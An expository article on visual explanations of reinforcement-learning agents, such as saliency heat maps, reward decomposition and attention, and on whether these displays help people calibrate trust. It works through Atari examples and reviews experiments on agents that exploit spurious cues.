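# Visual explanations of learned agents and the calibration of human trust

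## What would it mean to trust a learned agent by the right amount?

A learned agent is a program that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action, following a rule it learned in training rather than one a programmer wrote. Researchers train such agents to play video games, steer simulated cars and control robots. The rule is usually a neural network with a great many adjustable weights, and nobody can tell from the weights what the agent will do next. Researchers therefore show people heat maps over the agent's input, short clips of its behaviour, bar charts of the rewards it expects, altered images and diagrams of its rule. They hope that people who study these displays will judge better when to rely on the agent. Defining "better" requires terms from reinforcement learning and from the older study of how people work with automation.

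### A Pac-Man player

Most experiments on these displays use games, and Pac-Man is the example throughout. Huber (2024), in *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play the Atari version, Ms. Pac-Man. The player steers through a maze and earns 10 points for an ordinary pellet and 50 for a power pellet, which briefly makes the ghosts edible. Catching edible ghosts in succession earns 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 points. The player loses one of three lives by touching a ghost at any other time.

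At each step the agent receives an observation. In Huber's set-up this is a stack of four recent greyscale screen images, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. A single image would not show which way a ghost is moving. The agent then picks one of nine actions (eight joystick directions, or doing nothing), the game repeats that action for four frames, and the agent receives a reward, which in the standard version is the points gained during those frames. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy, written π. It may assign a single action to each situation or a probability to each possible action (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*).

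Reinforcement learning is the family of training methods that adjust a policy so that the agent collects more reward in total. The total has to include rewards that arrive later, since most moves in Pac-Man earn nothing by themselves and only bring the player closer to something. The usual formula adds up all future rewards and shrinks the distant ones:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the next one, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a power pellet that the player eats three steps later adds 0.9³ × 50, or about 36 points, to the value of the current move.

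The action value Q(s,a) is the average G to expect if the agent takes action a in situation s and follows its policy from then on. Suppose that at some junction Q(s, left) is 120 and Q(s, right) is 40. An agent that always takes the action with the highest value goes left. In Q-learning, a common training method, the program starts from arbitrary values and corrects them after every move:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a))

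The bracket compares the old estimate with the reward received plus the best value available in the new situation s′, and α sets the size of the correction. The resulting numbers are the agent's estimates and can be wrong, but several of the displays use them.

Reward also determines the agent's goal only indirectly. Huber trained three Pac-Man agents with the same algorithm, changing only the reward. One earned the ordinary game points, one was rewarded only for power pellets, and one lost an extra 100 points whenever a ghost caught it. A viewer who assumes that every Pac-Man agent is trying to get a high score will misread the power-pellet agent, even if it has learned its task well.

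### Why a high score does not settle the matter

An agent's score is the obvious guide to how far to trust it, but the score is an average over the games in the test, and in Pac-Man those games can be nearly identical. *Decision Making Agent Searching for Markov Models in Near-Deterministic World* (2011) points out that the ghosts of the original Pac-Man follow a complicated but fixed route, so a player can learn one long sequence of moves and ignore the screen. Ms. Pac-Man added randomness to the ghosts, but *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* (2020) observes that on the Atari emulator the game always begins in the same state and the same moves always produce the same game. Experimenters put some variety back by delaying the start. Huber's agents had to do nothing for a random number of steps, up to 30, before they could play.

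Some record scores come from memorised moves. *Where It Breaks* (2026), a case study of a Pac-Man agent built on a vision-language model, notes that an earlier system, HRA, stored successful action sequences for its maximum-score run, which did not carry over to other games. Agent57, a later system, beat the human reference score on all 57 Atari games in the standard set. Even so, *Where It Breaks* argues that a high total does not establish that an agent reliably finishes a level or can play a maze it has never seen.

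Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested this worry directly by having trained agents play Atari games modified to be simpler than the versions they had trained on. Human players coped with the changes, but the agents' performance collapsed across several algorithms and network designs, which suggests that the agents had scored well for the wrong reason. Ordinary testing could not have shown this because the standard games come without variations. *HackAtari* (2024) added 50 variations to 16 games to address this.

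An agent's reliability depends on the range of situations it faces. Suppose an agent wins 90% of its games in a familiar maze and 40% in a new one. Its overall success rate is 90% if new mazes never come up, 80% if they make up a fifth of the games, and 65% if they make up half. Someone who has seen only its record in the familiar maze cannot tell how much new mazes would lower its success rate. A display might help by letting people see, before a new maze comes up, how the agent picks its moves.

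### Trust, reliance and reliability

Engineers who study automation have long distinguished between trust, reliance and reliability, which people tend to conflate in everyday speech. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, such as handing over the controls or leaving them alone. Reliability is the rate at which the agent does what the person needs.

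People can trust automation too much or too little. Lee and See describe pilots who failed to intervene while the autopilot crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation malfunctioned. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits.

Trust affects reliance only indirectly. In Lee and See's account, a person first forms beliefs about how the agent works and what it will do, which researchers studying learned agents often call a mental model. These beliefs influence trust, and trust influences whether the person intends to rely on the agent, but she can act on that intention only if circumstances allow. She may trust an agent and intend to use it, but run out of time to switch it on. Reliance also depends on self-confidence. Lee and See cite an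 experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that was modelled on their own performance and was exactly as good. A strong Pac-Man player might likewise take over from an agent that she rates highly.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the agent's capability. Trust that exceeds capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is what Lee and See call distrust. Resolution is how much trust differs between more and less capable agents. It is poor when a large difference in capability produces only a small difference in trust. Lee and See add specificity, which is whether a person trusts the right part of the agent at the right time. For example, a viewer might rightly trust a Pac-Man agent to dodge ghosts but doubt that it will ever find the last pellets.

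*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) gives a stricter condition from the same literature, under which trust counts as calibrated only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. This matters because people can be right by luck. Someone who expects every agent to succeed 90% of the time is right about an agent that does, but will expect the same of a worse agent.

### A worked example

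Agent A succeeds in 90% of its runs and agent B in 60%. A viewer who has seen neither expects 75% from both. Display 1 moves her estimates to 90% for both agents, and Display 2 moves them to 85% for A and 65% for B.

| | Estimate for A (true: 90%) | Estimate for B (true: 60%) | Average trust | Average error | Gap between estimates (true: 30 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any display | 75% | 75% | 75% | 15 points | 0 |
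| After Display 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 15 points | 0 |
| After Display 2 | 85% | 65% | 75% | 5 points | 20 points |

Display 1 raises average trust by 15 points but doesn't change the average error, because the viewer is exactly right about A and 30 points too high about B. Display 2 cuts the average error to 5 points without changing average trust. Display 1 would look better in a study that counted higher trust as success. If large mistakes matter more than small ones, Display 1 is harmful, because it doubles the average squared error from 225 to 450, while Display 2 reduces it to 25.

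Before seeing either display, the viewer has an average estimate of 75%, which equals the true average of the two agents. Over the pair she is neither too trusting nor too suspicious, but she has no grounds for choosing between them. Suppose she hands over a task only to an agent that she expects to succeed at least 80% of the time. Before any display she uses neither agent, even though A meets her standard. With Display 1 she uses both, and B fails in four runs out of ten. With Display 2 she uses A but not B, which is the right decision by her own standard, although both of her estimates are still off by 5 points.

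Lee and See's design rule is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." Pictures may unfortunately work like Display 1. Lee and See describe experiments in which more realistic imagery made people trust a target-finding aid more and rely on it more, and others in which pilots followed an aid's advice more blindly when it included detailed pictures. Those aids were of an earlier generation, but if the effect carries over, the look of a display could raise trust whichever agent it shows.

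### How researchers measure trust

Researchers most often measure trust with a rating scale. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) asked people on a seven-point scale whether they would trust a system to make similar judgements. Scales are easy to use, and they can show whether people rate one agent above another. But a rating of 5 out of 7 can't be compared directly with a 60% success rate, so it can't show whether someone trusts the agent too much or too little. Ratings also predict behaviour poorly, which is why *Critical or Compliant?* had participants flag errors as well. One way to make trust comparable with performance is to ask people for a number in the same unit. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), which used a skin-cancer scenario, collected estimates of the system's accuracy alongside trust ratings.

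Another method asks people to choose between agents. Huber showed participants two Pac-Man players at a time, asked which one they would like to play on their behalf, and paid a bonus of ten cents for each correct choice. This measures resolution directly and avoids the vagueness of a rating scale, but it doesn't measure the level of trust. A viewer who expects 99% from agent A and 98% from agent B can choose correctly while overtrusting both, and B badly. A viewer who is only guessing will also be right half the time.

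Delegation comes closer to real use because the person decides whether to let the agent do the job, or whether to follow its advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of people who receive advice from AI systems. Eight of the studies report how often people agreed with the advice, and eight report how often they changed their minds after seeing it. They object that neither figure captures whether the advice was right. Suppose an adviser is right in 80 cases out of 100 and a person follows it in 80. Her agreement rate is 80% whether she followed it in the 80 cases where it was right, or in 60 of those and all 20 where it was wrong.

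Raees and Papangelis therefore prefer measures based on whether each piece of advice is correct. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Finer measures require the person's own answer before the advice is shown. They count how often people who were initially wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who were initially right reject wrong advice. In 20 of the 22 studies, participants did decide first, then saw the advice and could revise their answer. These measures are awkward to apply to an agent that plays Pac-Man, because a single turn in the maze is seldom right or wrong by itself and its consequences may take many moves to appear.

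The last method lets the agent act while a person watches and can take over control. The timing of a takeover can show when the person stopped trusting the agent, which no questionnaire records. But people also take over because they are confident in their own skill, and fail to take over because they are busy. In the experiments that Lee and See review, people whose only job was to monitor an automated system caught almost all of its failures, whereas people with several other tasks missed failures of a highly reliable one. A takeover also prevents anyone from seeing whether the agent would have failed. In a game, the experimenter can reload the position and let the agent play on, but this is impossible on a road.

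If the agent's true quality is unknown, these methods show only that trust changed, or that people trusted one agent more than another. They cannot distinguish Display 1 from an improvement. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* describes the usual test, which is to vary the system's trustworthiness on purpose and measure whether reliance changes with it. This requires at least two agents, or two versions of one, whose reliability the experimenter has already established. The warning about scores also applies to establishing that reliability. Huber treated each agent's average game score as its true quality, so a participant who preferred a cautious player with a lower average would have counted as mistaken, even if that player might do better in another maze.

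### One action or a whole policy

The displays give either local explanations, which cover a single action, such as why the agent turned left at a junction, or global explanations, which describe the agent's whole policy. Saulières, who sorted more than 250 papers by what their methods are meant to explain, adds a category between the two for explanations of a particular sequence of moves. The sequence often matters. In Huber's example, a warehouse robot crosses an empty stretch of floor, and its movement makes no sense to an onlooker who doesn't know which shelf it is heading for.

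Whether to trust an agent in future games depends on its policy, and a local explanation, which covers a single move, is a sample of one. A description of the policy, however, usually leaves out the reasons for each choice. The two kinds of explanation also depend on each other in practice. Huber ran no trial with local explanations alone, because somebody has to decide which moments to explain, and that decision already shapes the viewer's picture of the whole agent.

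Five kinds of display recur in this research. For reward bars, the designer must build the agent to split its reward into parts before training. Researchers can produce the other four for an agent that is already trained. The last column follows Huber's classification.

| Display | What the viewer sees | What it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map (saliency map) | The agent's input, with colour over the parts that most affect its output | One action |
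| Selected clips (policy summary) | A few short scenes or frames that represent how the agent behaves | The whole policy |
| Reward bars (reward decomposition) | The action value, split into one bar for each kind of reward | One action |
| Altered image (counterfactual image) | A changed version of the input for which the agent would have acted differently | One action |
| Graph or tree (surrogate model) | A diagram of a simpler model that copies the agent | The whole policy, and single actions through it |

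## How is a heat map of an agent's input made, and can it expose a bad agent?

One way to make a heat map is to obscure a small part of the agent's input image, run the network again and measure how much its output changes. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) developed this method for game-playing agents in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, and several later methods try to correct its faults.

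### Blurring the screen one patch at a time

The networks in that study have two outputs. The actor produces a raw score, called a logit, for each action. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. The critic produces a number, V, which estimates the agent's total future reward from the current situation.

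To measure how much one patch matters, the program first runs the network on the current frame I and keeps the logits u. It then makes a copy of the frame that is blurred around one point:

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

Here A is a blurred version of the whole frame, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The mask M is close to 1 at the chosen point and falls towards 0 within a few pixels, so I′ is blurred there and sharp everywhere else. The program runs the network on I′, leaving all earlier frames as they were, and gets new logits u′. The patch's score is half the squared change, added up over the actions:

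S = ½ Σ (uₐ − u′ₐ)²

The program repeats this across the screen. Greydanus and colleagues used frames of 80 by 80 pixels and scored one point in every 5-by-5 patch, so each frame needs 256 extra runs of the network. They then enlarged the grid of scores and laid it over the picture in blue. A red map for the critic uses ½(V − V′)² as the score instead.

They blurred the patch because painting a grey square over it would add edges and a colour that the network might react to, whereas a blur mostly removes information. If the blur covers the ball in Pong, the network still receives a smudge but can no longer locate the ball exactly.

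Suppose a Pong agent can move up, stay or move down, and its logits are 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0. Blurring the ball changes them to 0.8, 0.9 and −0.5. The score is

S = ½(1.2² + 0.4² + 0.5²) = ½(1.44 + 0.16 + 0.25) = 0.925

Blurring a piece of background changes the logits only to 1.9, 0.5 and −1.0, which gives a score of ½ × 0.1² = 0.005. The ball's score is 185 times as high, so the ball appears bright on the map and the background appears dark.

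Squaring discards the direction of the change, so blurs with different effects can look the same on the map. In this example, the blur switches the agent's first choice from moving up to staying put. A different blur that raised the first logit from 2.0 to 3.36 and left the others unchanged would also score 0.925, although it would only strengthen the agent's preference for moving up.

### Other ways to compute the map

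Before the blur method, most heat maps of agents used gradients. A gradient map shows how fast the action value Q(s,a) changes as each pixel changes, written ∂Q(s,a)/∂s. The whole map takes one backward pass through the network, which is far less computation than the blur method's 256 runs. But the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to a single pixel, and such changes seldom correspond to anything that could happen in the game. The resulting maps are often scattered and hard to read, a problem Greydanus and colleagues wanted to fix.

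Blurring has a similar problem in a milder form, since it shows a region rather than a thing. In 2018 Iyer, Li and colleagues, in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, masked whole objects instead. Their program finds each ghost, pellet and cherry in Ms. Pac-Man by comparing the screen with stored pictures, paints over one object in the background colour, and computes

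w = Q(s,a) − Q(s₀,a)

where s₀ is the screen without that object. A positive w means that the agent expects more reward with the object there, and a negative w means that it expects less. This keeps the sign that squaring throws away, but somebody has to supply the stored pictures.

Iyer and colleagues tested their maps on 40 people. Half predicted Pac-Man's next move from a clip followed by three screenshots, and half from the same clip followed by three object maps. The screenshot group was right 56.5% of the time and the map group 58.0%, which is not a significant difference. The maps did help in one trial, where three quarters of the screenshot group expected Pac-Man to turn left for a cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly expected it to continue down towards some pellets. The study compared two incomplete displays, because the maps left out the maze walls and made it hard to tell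 what each object was, and nobody saw a map laid over an ordinary screenshot.

Both methods can also highlight things that have little to do with the chosen action. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) gives the example of a chess position in which White traps a rook and a queen with a bishop move. White's own queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it makes White's position worse whatever White plays, so the action values change a great deal and the heat map highlights the queen. Removing a certain black pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive, so the heat map can highlight that pawn as well.

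Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), combines two quantities. The first is the drop in the chosen action's share of the softmax when the feature disappears:

Δp = P(s,â) − P(s′,â)

Here â is the chosen action, s′ is the altered state, and P is the softmax computed from the action values. If every value falls by the same amount, P stays the same and Δp is zero. The second quantity, K, measures how little the other actions change relative to one another. The program applies the softmax to the other actions alone, before and after the change, and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between the two results, which is zero when they are identical. Then

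K = 1 / (1 + D)  and  S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

S is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, so it is low whenever either of them is low.

The next table applies the three scores to the same numbers, treated as logits for the blur score and as action values for the other two. The starting values are 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and the agent chooses the first action.

| What the change does | Values afterwards | Half squared change (Greydanus) | Drop in chosen value (Iyer) | SARFA |
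|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hides the ball | 0.8, 0.9, −0.5 | 0.925 | 1.2 | 0.53 |
| Hides some background | 1.9, 0.5, −1.0 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Lowers every value by 1 | 1.0, −0.5, −2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Improves only the third action | 2.0, 0.5, 1.5 | 3.125 | 0 | 0.34 |

The squared change ranks the ball below the changes in the last two rows. SARFA ranks the ball first and ignores the uniform drop, but it still gives a fairly high score to the change that only improved another action.

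Puri and colleagues gave 40 chess players fifteen puzzles. The players solved 57% without a map, 72% with SARFA's maps, 41% with maps made by the blur method's formula and 25% with maps made by Iyer's. The paper describes Iyer's maps as marginally better than none, which its own figures contradict. A map of a strong program's correct move also hints at the solution, so the study measures how good the hint is, not whether players could have spotted a bad program.

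Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the action value and shares it out backwards through the network, one layer at a time. Suppose a neuron holds 12 units of relevance, and three neurons in the layer below contributed 3, 1 and −2 to its activity. A common rule ignores the negative contribution and divides the 12 units in proportion to the others, so the three neurons receive 9, 3 and 0. In general,

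Rⱼ = Σₖ [(aⱼwⱼₖ)⁺ / Σᵢ(aᵢwᵢₖ)⁺] Rₖ

where a is a neuron's activity, w is the weight of a connection, and ⁺ means that negative products count as zero. As long as each neuron hands on everything it receives, the relevance of all the pixels adds up to the action value. A pixel's brightness is then a share of a known total, which a blur score of 0.925 is not. The method also needs only one backward pass.

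Maps made this way can be too detailed for people without training in machine learning. In *Enhancing Explainability of Deep Reinforcement Learning through Selective Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Huber, Schiller and André therefore changed the rule in the image-processing layers so that each neuron passes all its relevance to its largest contributor. In the example above, the three neurons would receive 12, 0 and 0. Discarding the smaller contributions makes the map cleaner. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) lists several rules for Atari agents, including one for the bottom layers that divides relevance equally among a neuron's inputs regardless of their values.

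All of these methods analyse a network after training. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, instead built the map into the agent. Their network turns the screen into a grid of 27 by 20 locations and computes two lists of numbers for each location, a key and a value. The agent's memory produces a query q, another list of numbers. The network multiplies the query with each key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to see how well they match. A softmax over the grid then turns the matches into weights that sum to 1:

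Aᵢⱼ = exp(q·Kᵢⱼ) / Σ exp(q·K)  and  answer = Σ AᵢⱼVᵢⱼ

The network does this with four queries at every step. The part that chooses the action receives the four answers but not the grid, so a location with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing. In Ms. Pac-Man, the bright areas ran along the corridors ahead of the player, including empty ones. Blurring and masking do not easily show that an agent relies on a corridor being empty, because an empty corridor has nothing to remove.

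Mott and colleagues checked the attention weights by setting every weight below a tenth of the largest to zero. Scores in four games stayed broadly the same. They also pasted a fish into the image in Seaquest, a submarine game, at a place and time where none had appeared in training. The attention moved to the fish, and the agent turned and fired at it. The design did not reduce performance, since the agent's median score over the Atari games was 407% of the human reference, compared with 285% for a comparable network without attention. Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, also added an attention module with little effect on scores, although a second design with more faithful maps scored slightly lower.

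The designer has to choose this architecture before training, so it does not help with an agent that already exists. The weights also apply to the grid, where each location already mixes information from neighbouring pixels and earlier frames. Mott and colleagues acknowledge that the maps do not necessarily explain a decision fully.

### The hint-pixel experiment

Greydanus and colleagues also tested whether a heat map could reveal an agent that plays well for a bad reason. To make such agents for Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, they added a few pixels at the top of each frame that encoded the move an expert agent favoured, then trained new agents to predict the expert's moves. An agent could succeed by reading these hint pixels and ignoring the game. They trained control agents the same way but filled the hint pixels with random values, so these agents had to use the game itself.

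The researchers stopped training after three million frames, when every agent scored at or above the human baseline. Watching the agents play, they could not tell the two groups apart. The heat maps differed clearly in all three games, and the hint-reading agents' maps were bright at the hint pixels.

This is good evidence that the blur method can locate something an agent depends on, because the experimenters knew the right answer in advance. To find out whether other people could use the maps, they surveyed 31 students at Oregon State University. The students watched one hint-reading agent and one control agent play Breakout, then answered multiple-choice questions. They then watched the same clips with heat maps and answered again. The paper reports percentages, which correspond to these numbers of students:

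| Which agent has the more robust strategy? | Video alone | Video with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| The control agent (correct) | 11 | 18 |
| The hint-reading agent | 15 | 8 |
| Can't tell | 5 | 5 |

Seven more students gave the correct answer after seeing the maps, but 13 of the 31 still didn't, although the maps highlighted the flaw. In answer to another question, 21 students said that the hint-reading agent relied mainly on the hint pixels. At least three of them therefore noticed the cue but didn't name the control agent as more robust, so recognizing what an agent depends on doesn't always lead people to judge its reliability correctly.

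The result is weaker because everyone saw the heat maps second, after already spending time with each agent. Repeating the question after adding a display may also lead students to think they should change their answer. A second group that watched the plain clips twice would have shown how much of the improvement came from repetition. Students generally wrote in their comments that they had switched because the first agent attended to "the green dots", so the maps probably account for some of the change.

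The flaw was also unusually easy to see because the experimenters had planted it in one spot at the edge of the screen, where anyone who knows Breakout can tell that nothing important happens. Flaws such as misjudging distances or playing badly in an unfamiliar maze are not tied to one obviously irrelevant spot on the screen.

The survey also did not measure reliance. Students did not have to let either agent play for them or estimate how often it would succeed. Their choice between the two agents tested only resolution, and only for that one pair.

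### Flaws that nobody planted

Researchers have since used heat maps to find real flaws in agents, most convincingly when they followed the map with an experiment. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of Sonic the Hedgehog, a game in which the player runs to the right. Heat maps made with the blur method highlighted the timer and score in the corner. These numbers change as the player advances, so an agent can use them to work out where it is in a level it has already learned.

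Song and colleagues then trained an agent that received only the scoreboard, and it still reached the target reward on the training levels. Next they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training and tested the agents on unseen levels. Average reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. The heat map had suggested that the agents were using the scoreboard. The two experiments confirmed this and showed that using the scoreboard made the agents worse at new levels.

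Greydanus and colleagues' heat maps of their weak Ms. Pac-Man agents lit up along the corridors, which change appearance as Pac-Man eats the pellets, but not on the ghosts or Pac-Man. This led the researchers to look at the reward, and they found that the agent lost nothing when a ghost caught it. The missing penalty is a plausible explanation, and one of Huber's agents did have that penalty. But Greydanus and colleagues left using such findings to improve the agents for future work, so they did not show that adding a penalty would have fixed the problem.

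More recent work measures relevance over many frames instead of inspecting single ones. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added up the relevance of each object's pixels and averaged the totals over 50 fixed screens. They compared four training algorithms in Breakout, with ten agents for each. The bricks received about 60% of the relevance in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, and about 20% in agents trained with A2C and PPO.

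Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all of their reward at some stages of training, but the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall affected none of them. In the unaltered game, QR-DQN had scored about as well as A2C and PPO, at around 400 points, so its score did not reveal this weakness. Maps computed in three other ways, including with gradients and blurring, also showed the reliance on bricks. This is stronger evidence than the hint-pixel experiment provided that heat maps can reveal hidden weaknesses, but the people who found these weaknesses were specialists who could alter the game and run it again.

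A suspicious bright patch can also matter less than it seems to. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) applied the blur method to networks that had learned to estimate the reward in Atari games. In Seaquest, the network depended mainly on the score display, much as the Sonic agents had depended on theirs. Removing the display made the estimated reward noisy, but an agent trained on that noisy reward did about as well at the real game as one trained with the display present. The map correctly showed that the network was sensitive to the display, but not how well an agent trained on the network's estimates would play.

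The opposite mistake is to trust an agent because its map looks reassuring. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) presents maps of Pong agents in which the ball and both paddles are bright. This looks like good play, since a person has to watch all three to get the ball past an opponent. But when the researchers hid the opponent, the same agent could no longer return the ball. The built-in opponent follows the ball up and down, so its paddle shows roughly where the ball is, and the agent had learned to depend on this cue. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) identified the same flaw in agents that received the positions as numbers instead of images, including some that won by an average score of 21–0.

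The Pong map was accurate, because the opponent's paddle did affect the agent's output. It raised no suspicion because a good player would also watch that paddle. The students in the hint-pixel survey could recognise a bad cue by its position on the screen, but in Pong somebody had to remove the opponent to learn what the agent used it for. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) applies interventions of this kind to the conclusions that researchers draw from heat maps.

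## Do heat maps show what people read into them?

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out rows of bricks, and a tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the top rows. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Akanksha Atrey, Kaleigh Clary and David Jensen argue that a heat map that is bright at the tunnel can't establish that a trained agent is aiming there, though viewers may be tempted to conclude this. The map records how the network's output changed when a program altered some pixels, while the claim that the agent is aiming at the tunnel is about concepts, namely an object in the game and a plan that takes many frames to carry out.

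### From pixels to concepts

Breakout tracks the ball, the paddle and the remaining bricks, and draws each screen from them. The network turns the screen into a score for each action, and a sequence of actions makes up the agent's behaviour. A heat-map program changes the screen but not the game behind it. The result is usually a picture the game could never draw, such as a wall with one smudged corner. The agent saw nothing like it in training, so its response may reveal little about normal play.

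The same pixels can also stand for several things. A gap in the wall is a tunnel, a dark patch at a particular spot, and a sign that the game has been running for a while. The map could be bright there whichever of these the agent uses, so brightness alone doesn't show which one it is.

Atrey and colleagues also reviewed how researchers used heat maps. They started with 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents in 11 of them. Every claim treated the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only 3 came with an experiment. Two of those were by Annasamy and Sycara (2019), who suspected that their Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route. They put an extra pellet right beside the route, and the agent carried on without eating it.

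Some of the other claims would be hard to refute by any experiment. Zahavy and colleagues (2016) wrote that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and Yang and colleagues (2018) that a racing agent "celebrates in advance" when it nears its goal. Atrey and colleagues recommend putting every such claim into one form:

{concepts X} are bright ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

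In this form, the claim about the tunnel is that the bright bricks show the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and that it therefore moves the paddle to send the ball there. This version can be tested, because the network's weights stay fixed after training. If the agent recognises tunnels, a tunnel should be about equally bright on the heat map wherever it is.

### Three tests

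Atrey and colleagues ran such tests with ToyBox, a rewritten set of Atari games whose contents an experimenter can edit. When the experimenter moves an object, the game draws the new screen, so the agent never receives an impossible picture. The researchers trained agents for two games and made three kinds of heat map, using gradients, blurring and object masking.

They first tested the tunnel by mirroring the bricks, mirroring the ball and paddle as well, and sliding the bricks sideways by various distances. The tunnel became dimmer on the heat map when it moved left and brighter when it moved right, and moving the ball and paddle to the far left did not make the pattern symmetrical. The brightness therefore depended heavily on the tunnel's position on the screen, which is evidence against the agent having a general skill of aiming at tunnels. However, the test measured brightness, not where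 the agent sent the ball. The result would also fit an agent that aims only at tunnels in the places where it usually digs them.

The other two tests used Amidar, in which the player covers a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as bright on the heat maps as the player's figure. Amidar is deterministic, so the agent might have learned to use the score to track its position along a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways. They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with random numbers at similar intervals, froze it, or started it at 3,000 and counted down.

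All four changes affected the agent's reward to different degrees, usually by making the agent die early. The brightness of the score display hardly differed from that in the unaltered game. For the object maps, the correlations between the change in reward and the change in brightness were 0.274, 0.142, 0.041 and 0.119, in the order of the four changes above. According to the paper's text, only one of these is significant, but its table lists three as significant. With 1,000 time steps, even a weak correlation reaches significance, and the largest here accounts for less than 8% of the variation (0.274² = 0.075). The correlations for the blur maps lay between −0.10 and −0.02.

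The heat map correctly showed that the agent depended on the score display, but it gave almost no indication of which changes would do the most harm. The experiment doesn't rule out the original hypothesis. Resets and random numbers, which break the steady order of the score, did more damage than the other two changes, as one might expect if the agent uses the score to navigate. But a score that counts down from 3,000 should have disrupted such an agent too.

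The last hypothesis was that the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them, because enemies seemed brighter on the heat map when they were close to the player. Atrey and colleagues measured distance and brightness over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, then moved the enemies closer to the player and farther away. A negative correlation in the table means that an enemy was brighter when it was closer.

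| Enemy | Object map, ordinary play | Object map, enemy moved | Blur map, ordinary play | Blur map, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

The correlation of −0.298 for enemy 2 probably has a misplaced decimal point, because its p-value of 0.35 fits a correlation of about −0.03. Atrey and colleagues go too far in concluding that brightness and distance were unrelated even in ordinary play. Enemy 4 was brighter when close on the object maps, and all five enemies were brighter when close on the blur maps. This pattern mostly disappeared when the experimenters moved the enemies, and only enemy 1 on the blur maps kept a small significant correlation in the expected direction. Something else that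 varies with distance in ordinary play, perhaps the part of the maze, probably produced most of the pattern.

### A bad map or a bad reading?

A claim like these can fail because the map misrepresented the network or because the person misread an accurate map. Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, object that Atrey and colleagues' method cannot distinguish these two causes. They therefore measured the maps' fidelity, meaning how closely a map matches what the agent computes, without human readers.

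The first check comes from Adebayo and colleagues (2018), who devised it for image classifiers. A program replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and makes a new heat map after each step. This destroys what the network has learned, so the map should change a lot. Adebayo and colleagues found that some methods' maps depended only weakly on the weights. Such a map can look sensible because it traces the edges of objects in the picture, but it would look much the same for an untrained network.

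A map can pass this check because it depends on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. A second kind of check hides or reveals pixels in the order the map ranks them. In a deletion test, the program removes the brightest pixels first and measures how quickly the network's output falls. In an insertion test, it starts from a fully hidden screen and uncovers the brightest pixels first. If the ranking is good, the output recovers early, which gives a large area under the curve of output against pixels uncovered. Huber and colleagues chose insertion because deletion is too similar to the way the maps are made. They uncovered 84 of the 7,056 pixels at each step.

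They also separated two things that an action value mixes together. Part of Q(s,a) reflects how good the situation is whatever the agent does, written V(s). The rest is the advantage of the particular action:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

When Pac-Man is surrounded by edible ghosts, every move may have a high value, and only the advantage distinguishes one move from another. A heat map can be accurate about the state's overall value but not about the advantage, or the reverse.

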